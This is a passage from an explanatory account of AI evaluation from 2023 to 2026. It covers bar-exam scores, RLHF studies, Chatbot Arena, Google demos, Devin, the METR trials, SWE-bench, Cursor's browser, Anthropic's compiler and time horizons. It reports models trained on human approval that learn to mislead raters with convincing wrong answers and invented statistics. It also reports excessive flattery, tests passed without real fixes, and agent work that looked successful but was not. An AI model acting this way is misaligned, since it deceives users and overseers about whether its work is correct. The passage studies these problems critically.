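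Even careful users see only the errors they come across in their own use, as the buyers of expert systems did, so measuring an error rate requires a test with known answers.

### The bar exam

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included dozens of such tests. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. OpenAI placed the score in the top 10% of test takers. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had scored 213, around the 10th percentile.

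A percentile depends on who else took the test. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, could find no source for GPT-4's percentile in OpenAI's report, but it roughly matched a chart from a February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the February exam have already failed the July one, and they tend to score lower. In Illinois the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

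Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile against three other groups, using July results for one and assuming a bell-shaped distribution of scores for the other two.

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(The abstract gives 48th instead of 45th for the whole exam in the bottom row.) GPT-4 ranks lower in that row because it is compared only with candidates who passed. Suppose 30 of 100 first-time candidates fail. GPT-4 beats 62 of the 100, including all 30 who failed, so it beats 32 of the 70 who passed, or 46%.

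Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the original researchers had graded the essays. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, those researchers rejected his conclusion. Neither side disputed that GPT-4 had improved enormously, and its score of 298 is a passing one in every state that uses the Uniform Bar Exam. But a law firm also wants to know how often the model will misstate the law in a memo, which a percentile doesn't measure.

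The bar result got far more attention than the poor scores in the same table of OpenAI's report. GPT-4 ranked below the 5th percentile on the programming contest site Codeforces, solved 3 of 45 hard problems from another coding site, and did no better than GPT-3.5 on an English literature exam. OpenAI also warned in the report that the model was "not fully reliable". Later models have scored far higher on those coding tests. But the weaknesses were public from the day GPT-4 was released in 2023, so anyone who paid too much for AI because of the bar exam had overlooked a published warning.

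### Training on human approval

People's opinions did more than sell these models. Developers also used them in training, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. People compare or rate a model's outputs.
2. Developers train another model, the reward model, to predict those ratings.
3. They adjust the language model until its outputs earn high predicted ratings.

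If raters cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing one, training will reward both. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how much this matters. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Correct judgements earned more money, and none of the judges knew which outputs came from the trained models.

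| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, public votes on chatbots | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy automatic tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had hardly become more accurate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) notes that correctness fell by 1.8 points in the setting with public votes. In the setting with ratings of similar answers, the raters were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance.

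The trained model's wrong answers contained more consistent arguments, and their invented quotations and statistics were more believable. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that a student wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones but still made more mistakes.

The change could harm customers. Suppose 40 programs in 100 are correct and a customer accepts all of those. At the old rate, the customer would also accept about 18 wrong ones, so 31% of the accepted programs would be faulty. At the new rate, 42% would be faulty, but the customer would accept more programs and might well think the product had improved.

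A later examination of the code showed that the experiment is a poor guide to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the software had cut the passages so short during training that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never received the passages. With no way to learn to answer correctly, the language model could improve its reward only by sounding convincing. In the critics' own runs, it answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

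Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then repeated the public-vote setting with full passages, a newer model and some other changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the other two settings or the study with human raters. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. It no longer fell as the reward rose, though, so the short passages alone do not explain the earlier decline.

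The original team replied, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, that cutting texts is common in training software. They said they had deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. That is reasonable to study, but their paper had presented the set-up as standard practice.

The human raters accepted wrong answers even with the passages in front of them, and the critique does not change that. But it does suggest that training on approval teaches a model to persuade mainly when the judge cannot check the answer and the model cannot find it, and developers can do something about both conditions.

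Other evidence shows that answers can get higher ratings while becoming less honest. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In one set of tests, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and statements that were true but misleading.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). OpenAI later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and that the users who tried the update early had seemed to like it. The wider public complained within days. Public testing worked quickly in this case because flattery is easy to spot in a text, but an invented statistic can go unnoticed for much longer.

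### Ranking models by votes

Since 2023 the website Chatbot Arena has turned users' opinions into a ranking. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings, in much the same way as chess organisations rate players. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, it should win this share of their contests:

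1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. The users bring their own questions and don't know which company's model they are voting for, which removes two advantages that presenters usually have. But Wen and colleagues point out that these users are untrained and may spend only a minute on a question. Companies use the results to train and advertise their models.

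In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that selection was again affecting the ratings, because the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. If all 27 were equally good and luck typically moved a measured rating by 10 points in either direction, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release would gradually correct the error, but only after the company had announced the inflated rating.

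The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with freely available weights together received about 30%. Extra data lets a developer learn what the voters like. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues found that training on the site's data could more than double a model's win rate on a related test. The site's organisers disputed some of the figures and denied treating anyone unfairly.

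Meta had advertised second place for an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation. The version that the public could download came in around 30th when the site tested it. Outsiders discovered the difference within days because they could download the model and run it themselves.

### Two Google demonstrations

Google announced Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT, on 6 February 2023. In an advertisement, a user asked which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. Bard's reply included the claim that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but astronomers in Chile had photographed one in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell 7.7% that day, a loss of about $100 billion.

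Selecting outputs works only if the people selecting can recognise a good one. Google had chosen this answer to show the product at its best, but nobody had checked the astronomy. Its staff had apparently trusted the answer because it was fluent, as a customer might.

Investors had other reasons to worry about Alphabet, which weakens the share price fall as evidence that prices depend on demonstrations, though it looks like the best evidence from this period. A wrong fact about a telescope mattered little to a company that earned its money from advertising. The day before the fall, Microsoft had shown a new version of its Bing search engine, built on an OpenAI model, and Google offered little in reply at an event in Paris on the day of the fall. The Bing demonstration also contained mistakes. The researcher Dmitri Brereton found that it had misstated figures from a clothing company's accounts,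 but Microsoft's shares did not fall comparably. Fear that Google would lose its search business explains that difference better than the errors do. By mid-May Alphabet's shares were above their price before the advertisement.

In December 2023 Google released a six-minute video of Gemini, the successor to the model family behind Bard. Gemini appeared to watch a man's hands and chat with him about what he was doing. When he made the gestures for rock, paper and scissors, it promptly named the game. Google said in the video's description that it had shortened the answers and reduced the delays. The day after the release, it confirmed to Bloomberg that its developers had actually given the model still pictures and typed instructions, including a hint that the gestures were part of a game.

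Readers also needed to check how Google chose its test scores. Google advertised a score of 90.0% for its largest Gemini model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, against the 86.4% in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Gemini worked through each question 32 times, and Google used the majority answer when enough of the attempts agreed. Gemini scored 83.7% with the simpler method used for GPT-4's figure.

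Alphabet's shares rose about 5% the day after the launch and fell just over 1% the next day, when reports about the video had spread. If the video had been holding up the price, the shares should have fallen further. Investors may have cared more that Google had a competitive model, which the test scores supported under either method. The video misrepresented the 2023 product, but it roughly anticipated a version of Gemini that Google gave phone users less than two years later, in 2025, which could hold a spoken conversation about whatever the camera was showing.

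## Coding systems and code that nobody reads, 2021–2026

Anyone can run a program and see what it does, so code ought to be easier to judge than an essay. GitHub's Copilot, an early AI coding tool that appeared in 2021, suggested a few lines at a time, and the programmer could read each suggestion before accepting it. By early 2026, groups of AI agents were writing a million lines in a week, more than anyone was going to read. People who pay for such code need another way to find out whether it works.

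### Tests, review and use

An automatic test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Tests are easy to repeat, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of. A payroll program can pass a hundred tests and still pay people wrongly on 29 February if no test includes that date.

In a human review, another programmer reads a change before it becomes part of the main program. Reviewers can spot a missing case, a security hole or a needlessly complicated design. But review is slow, and reviewers often disagree.

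Everyday use exposes faults that testers and reviewers did not expect. Customers notice a crash immediately, but they may not notice a wrong total for months, or a security hole until an attacker exploits it.

Coding systems don't succeed every time, and researchers use two scores with confusingly similar names to describe repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and it follows the same formula as the chance of getting at least one good story from GPT-2. Pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others:

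pass^k = pᵏ

If a system succeeds 70% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@k) is 99.8%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^k) is 17%. A demonstration resembles pass@k, because the presenters need only one good run to show. For a business that has a system process its invoices every night, pass^k is the relevant measure, because one bad night costs money. To have a 95% chance of five nights without a failure, the business needs a system that succeeds 99% of the time.

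A company with reliable tests for correctness can achieve the pass@5 success rate by running the system five times and keeping a version that passes.

The formulas assume that failures are random. If a system instead always succeeded at 70% of tasks and always failed at the rest, both scores would be 70%, and users could learn which tasks to give it.

### Devin

In March 2024 a start-up called Cognition launched Devin, which it presented as a fully autonomous software engineer. A video showed Devin completing a paid job from the freelance website Upwork without human help. The company, which had raised $21 million, also reported that Devin had resolved 13.86% of the problems it attempted in SWE-bench, a collection of real repairs to open-source software. The previous best score was about a third of that.

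At first only selected users could try Devin. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, describe a trial at their company, Answer.AI. The first two tasks went well. Devin moved data from one online service into a Google spreadsheet in about an hour, with a few minutes of human attention, and built a planet tracker for a colleague who gave all his instructions by phone. But over the month the team recorded 14 failures, 3 successes and 3 unclear results in 20 tasks.

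Some of Devin's failures looked like successes. It made a website colour theme that appeared to work, until a tester tried to modify it and found that the colours came from the default settings. Devin also spent more than a day attempting something that the hosting service did not support. One team member spent several hours working through Devin's attempts at a feature, then gave up and wrote the feature unaided in about 90 minutes. The team found no pattern in which tasks succeeded, so it could not choose suitable ones in advance.

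Three successes in 20 is 15%, close to Cognition's own score of 13.86%. The match is partly luck, because the tasks were different and a sample of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%. Still, a buyer who relied on the score and ignored the video would have had roughly the right expectations from the start.

Husain and colleagues concluded that company valuations had "minimal relationship to real-world utility". They collected no data on valuations, so this is an opinion from users of one product. Their trial came ten months after the launch video, but restricted access caused much of that delay. Cognition put Devin on general sale in December 2024, and an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI published *Testing Devin* (2024) the same month. Devin completed one of his ten tasks and part of another, for a total of $212.

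Four months later the same engineer was also paying for Devin to work on his personal projects. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), he compared it to having three to five interns for each engineer and called $500 a month a good investment, although it still failed when a task became slightly more complex. A tool that often fails can be worth buying if the customer can easily tell when it has failed.

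By 2026 Devin could do much harder work. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that a Cognition engineer used Devin that September to factor an 862-bit number, a public record at the time. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors together. But this was one success by the product's own maker, so it doesn't show how often a customer will get a working result.

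### METR's trial of experienced developers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether AI saved programmers time. It recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects. On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

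The developers listed 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway, averaging about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When developers could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR paid them $150 an hour.

The table converts the results to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

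| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on time taken | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% | 76 |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 |

AI made the developers slower, but they believed it had made them faster. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%.

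Becker and colleagues watched screen recordings and interviewed the developers to find out why AI had slowed them down. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The developers also knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was greater on the kinds of task they knew best. The researchers said that AI might still save a lot of time on a small new project, or for someone unfamiliar with the code.

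The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. But a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Time saved is therefore a credence good, even for an expert who can judge every line of the code.

Many of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial, although it had apparently slowed them down. This weakens the argument that investors can judge a product by whether customers come back. The developers may have had good reasons to continue, since some found working with AI less tiring, but a business that bought the software to cut its wage bill would still have been disappointed.

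Far stronger models have replaced those tested in the 2025 trial, so its 19% figure does not show how coding systems perform in late 2026.

### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 25% for the developer whom AI helped most.

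METR considered its estimates unreliable and probably too low, because developers were avoiding the half of the trial that banned AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks he or she was assigned to do without AI. METR had also reduced the pay to $50 an hour, so developers lost less money by refusing.

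Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the other seven, so it saves 15% of the total time. If the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial will measure no saving.

Agents also made working time harder to define. A developer could start an agent on one task and do something else while it ran, so the hours recorded for a task no longer showed how much attention the developer had given it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that newer models brought "material acceleration" but that this kind of trial could no longer measure it reliably.

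According to the four-link claim, people can stay too optimistic when good measurements are missing. In this case, they were missing partly because developers liked the product too much to work without it, and the best available figure probably understated its value. But the first trial showed that developers' enthusiasm does not prove AI saved them time.

### Repairs that pass the tests

Each task in SWE-bench comes from a real problem in an open-source project. As Epoch AI explains, the AI system receives a description of the problem and the project's code as it was before the repair, and writes a change to fix the problem. Automatic tests that failed because of the problem should then pass, and those that passed before should still pass. The most widely quoted version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks that people screened for fairness.

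A project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, usually want more than that. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes an experiment in which four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

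The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much reviewers differ. METR therefore divided the AI systems' acceptance rates by 68%. If maintainers accepted a model's repairs on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score would be 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have refused about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models' test scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates. Some of the refused changes did not fix the problem or broke something else. Others worked but were too long or did not follow the project's conventions.

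These reasons matter to different people. A customer who only runs the program cares whether it works, and by that standard fewer than half of the changes were bad. The maintainers also have to repair and extend the code for years, and a confusing change makes every later change harder to make.

The experiment was harder on the AI systems than ordinary work would be, because each system had only one attempt, while a human developer whose change is rejected can read the comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions might have fixed many of the problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Later systems have overtaken Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest model in the experiment.

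OpenAI had already given up on SWE-bench Verified as a measure of the best systems when METR published these results. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) reports that the company argued on 23 February 2026 that flawed tests and contamination had made the benchmark unsuitable. Contamination means that a model has seen the answers during training, which can easily happen when the original repairs are public. Epoch AI had estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were faulty, so small differences between very high scores meant little. Devin's 13.86% on the original SWE-bench had been a record less than two years earlier.

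### Cursor's web browser

On 14 January 2026 Cursor, the company behind the editor in METR's trial, published a blog post about agents that had worked on a web browser for close to a week and written more than a million lines of code. The post included a short video and a link to the code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works". *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that his announcement had drawn more than 6 million views.

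Other programmers tried to build the browser. A program like this can't run until a compiler translates its source code into machine instructions, and certain errors in the code prevent that. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) reported two days after the announcement that the compiler had stopped with 34 errors. The blogger checked the last 100 saved changes and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor had not provided build instructions or identified a version that worked.

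Cursor then repaired the code and added instructions. On 19 January the programmer Simon Willison built the browser on his own computer and used it to open Google's home page and his blog. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), he found the pages legible and mostly correct, with obvious faults such as a huge plus sign floating near the search button. He was impressed, having predicted that AI would not reach this standard until 2029.

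Wilson Lin, the engineer in charge, explained the broken versions in an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). About 2,000 agents had worked at once, saving thousands of changes an hour. Lin let them introduce small errors because they would have had to wait for one another if every change had to compile. The blogger's search showed that Cursor had published code that outsiders could not use, but it did not show that the browser had never worked, because 100 changes could represent just a few minutes' work at the agents' speed.

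The agents could check their work by consulting copies of the official web standards, reading compiler errors, and comparing screenshots with reference images of how a page should look. These checks favour a browser that displays pages correctly. The version in Lin's demonstration could not run JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because an agent had switched it off while others worked on that part.

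Truell had also said that the part of the browser that draws pages was built "from-scratch". A commenter on the forum Hacker News, nindalf, listed human-written components in the code, including one for reading web pages and another for running JavaScript, and dismissed the project as a wrapper around them. This went too far because, as Willison pointed out, an existing engine would not have produced such strange display faults. But Lin confirmed that the agents had borrowed a component for arranging items on a page, which he thought they perhaps should have written themselves. He had never told them how much outside code to use.

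The browser also had far more code than it needed. A developer quoted in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* said that two other independent browser projects did much more with much less code. Annoyed by the publicity, embedding-shapes tried to build a browser with a single agent. Willison recounts in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026) that this took three days and 20,000 lines of code, and that the resulting program displayed web pages without any borrowed Rust components. Cursor's critic confirmed that AI agents could build a simple browser, but also showed that the million lines were poor evidence of how much Cursor's agents had achieved.

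### Anthropic's C compiler

In early 2026 Anthropic had 16 agents write a compiler for C, the language used for much of the world's basic software. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build Linux, a large operating system, and passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

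Carlini's main job was to design checks, because the agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem. Linux was difficult to check because its thousands of files form a single program. Carlini had the agents compile most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with their own. If the resulting system failed, the fault was probably in the files their compiler had handled. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added tests that blocked such changes.

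The announcement listed the compiler's weaknesses. The compiler relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, its own tools for the final steps of building a program were faulty, and the programs it produced ran slowly. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but did not fully succeed. Anthropic released all the code, so anyone could try the compiler.

Within hours, users reported that the compiler could not build the example program in its own instructions, which only prints "Hello world". On some ordinary computers, it looked in the wrong place for two standard files. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), a comparison published on 8 February, found that the compiler compiled all 2,844 Linux files in the test without an error, but the next step, linking them into one working program, failed with about 40,000 errors. Carlini had reported a version of Linux that started up, but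 that demonstration used GCC's tools for the final steps, so differences in the set-up may explain part of the disagreement.

The same comparison tested SQLite, a widely used database program. The version built with Anthropic's compiler gave correct answers but ran 737 times slower than the version built with GCC, even with GCC's speed improvements switched off. It took more than two hours to finish work that the GCC version finished in 10 seconds. One database query accounted for almost all the extra time, and the rest of the work took roughly ten times as long as with GCC. Someone who checked only whether the answers were right would not notice any of this.

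Chris Lattner, who has designed widely used compilers, read the code. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he called the compiler real progress and compared it to the work of a strong team of undergraduates. He saw nothing new in its design and thought the agents had aimed to pass tests in ways that would keep the compiler from handling other programs well.

John Regehr, whose research group builds tools for finding faults in compilers, tested that concern. Two of his tools generate random C programs, and a tester can check whether each program gives the right result after compilation. In earlier tests, the compiler had silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from the other. Regehr (2026) used another AI system, OpenAI's Codex, to fix each fault he found. After 11 repairs, he ran about 200,000 new programs from each tool overnight and found no more mistranslations.

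By the rule used for driverless cars, 200,000 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 67,000. That limit applies only to the kinds of program that the tool writes, and Regehr expected faults elsewhere. He noted that the compiler could easily have been too specialised to repair, but it was not.

Regehr verified a great deal about the compiler's behaviour but understood very little of its code. He did not read the repairs closely enough to know whether they were good in any deeper sense. "I don't care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler," he wrote, using a popular term for code that people accept from AI without reading.

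### Code in late 2026

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae. Its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. Anthropic sells Claude and its staff know how to use it, so other companies may be well behind. In February, METR put Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at about 4% of changes on the code-sharing site GitHub.

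The share of code that AI writes does not show how much useful work AI does. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour a task was forecast to take, but they finished more slowly. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the real benefit at Anthropic, where contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' total output. His calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

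There is good evidence that code can pass its tests and still be unsafe to leave unread. Anthropic's compiler had a 99% pass rate on most test collections and still mistranslated ordinary arithmetic, and some SWE-bench repairs passed every test without fixing the problem. Carlini, who once had a job finding security holes in companies' products, was uneasy about programmers releasing software they had never personally verified. Ordinary tests give especially weak protection against attackers, who look for inputs that nobody tested.

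But the compiler also shows that better tests can replace much of the reading. Regehr's tools found faults that the original tests had missed, and an AI system repaired them without a person studying the code. Reading is also an imperfect safeguard, since maintainers in METR's experiment rejected almost a third of the repairs that people had written and their own projects had accepted. If agents take over maintenance too, some of the untidiness that maintainers objected to may matter less.

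Compilers are unusually easy to test, however, because testers can compare the output with GCC's. A company that orders a new booking system has no trusted version to compare it with. It can write tests, start with a few customers and keep the old system running for a while, which should catch frequent faults within weeks. Rare faults and rising maintenance costs take longer to appear. None of these studies compares the faults in unread and reviewed code at a working business, so they cannot show how serious those later problems will be. Even so, customers can judge this software better than the 1954 audience could judge what it was shown, because they can already see whether most of the software works.

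## Tests that AI systems outgrew, 2025–2026

A customer can find out whether a particular program works, but it has become harder to find out how much a new AI system can do in general. IBM sold Watson for Oncology for years without anyone testing it properly. In 2025 and 2026, researchers often tested new systems within weeks, but the systems passed nearly every test.

Replacing an outgrown test takes time and money. If a task takes an expert a 40-hour week, timing four experts on it takes 160 hours. Fifty such tasks would take 8,000 hours and cost $800,000 at $100 an hour, not including the cost of designing them. Public tests also become unreliable when their answers leak into training data. OpenAI argued that this had happened to SWE-bench Verified. Much valuable work, such as choosing what to research next, has no answer key, so a person has to grade every attempt.

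### Measuring ability in human hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, introduced the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and it usually finishes them several times faster than the person would.

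METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses the geometric mean, so times of two and eight hours average to four. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
2. An AI system attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
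3. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time.
4. It reads off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the time at which it crosses 80%.

If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve has this form:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and β is 1, the odds of success are even on a 12-hour task and 4 to 1 on a three-hour task, so the 80% horizon is three hours. The 99% horizon, the figure that matters to a company that can't tolerate failures, is only seven minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result.

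Measuring AI systems by how long their tasks take people can mislead, though the measure is easy to understand. The newsletter Understanding AI said that GPT-5, which managed tasks of about three hours, could do tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2, which managed tasks of about two seconds. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks barely got harder for the systems between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute that horizons had grown exponentially.

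### The suite runs out of hard tasks

In March 2025 the leading models had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 50 minutes. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put that length at more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR had just enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the lengths of the rest.

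Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the next month. METR put its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, horizons take about sixteen months to grow from 5.3 hours to 66, so using the suite, METR could not place the model's progress more precisely than that.

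METR also recalculated the estimate under other reasonable assumptions.

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 7 h 11 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Treating tasks longer than 8 hours as 8 hours | about 10–11 h |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | about 8 h, very uncertain |

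Extra successes on short tasks would lower the 50% horizon because they make METR's fitted curve steeper. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve slope gently, so it stays above 50% for longer. Without those failures, the 50% horizon shrinks while the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to more than two hours.

Opus 4.6's result was much lower without the public tasks. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of research tasks on which the model did very well, and METR suspected that it only reflected how much a few tasks can move the result. The drop also looks like a sign that the model had seen the answers, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

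Other corrections raise the estimates. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took those failures into account, which raised the estimated horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Outsiders could therefore be fairly confident about how fast horizons were growing, but much less so about their length.

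On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Better statistics could not fix this, because the suite had no task longer than 30 hours and few that the newest models always failed.

In January, Cotra, who works at METR, publicly forecast the longest horizon at the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours. By 5 March she thought the forecast was much too low.

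### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November METR published new results for public models in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". METR had added tasks that should take people far longer than any in the old suite, and some open-ended tasks that a program cannot mark.

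Models had continued to improve on long tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year. A working week is about 40 hours, so the models had reached the top of Cotra's likely range with almost six weeks of the year left.

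METR chose open-ended tasks that matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on the same work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements are in some tension, but both describe models that METR could not yet rely on to design tests, and the second shows clear improvement over the year.

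Longer tasks will keep METR's tests ahead of AI systems only briefly. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a week-long horizon will reach a month in a little over seven months, and timing four people on a month-long task takes about 640 hours of work. One contributor to the online discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests cheaper methods, such as having AI judges estimate a task's difficulty or drawing on data from ordinary use. Many of these would not measure horizons in human hours, so METR might learn whether AI speeds up research tenfold but never learn whether AI's horizon exceeds 200 hours.

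### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

Many other tests have the same trouble. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. For each one they compared the spread of the top five scores with the error to expect from a test of that size:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

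saturation index = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means the top five are too close to tell apart. Akhtar and colleagues counted 0.7 or above as high.

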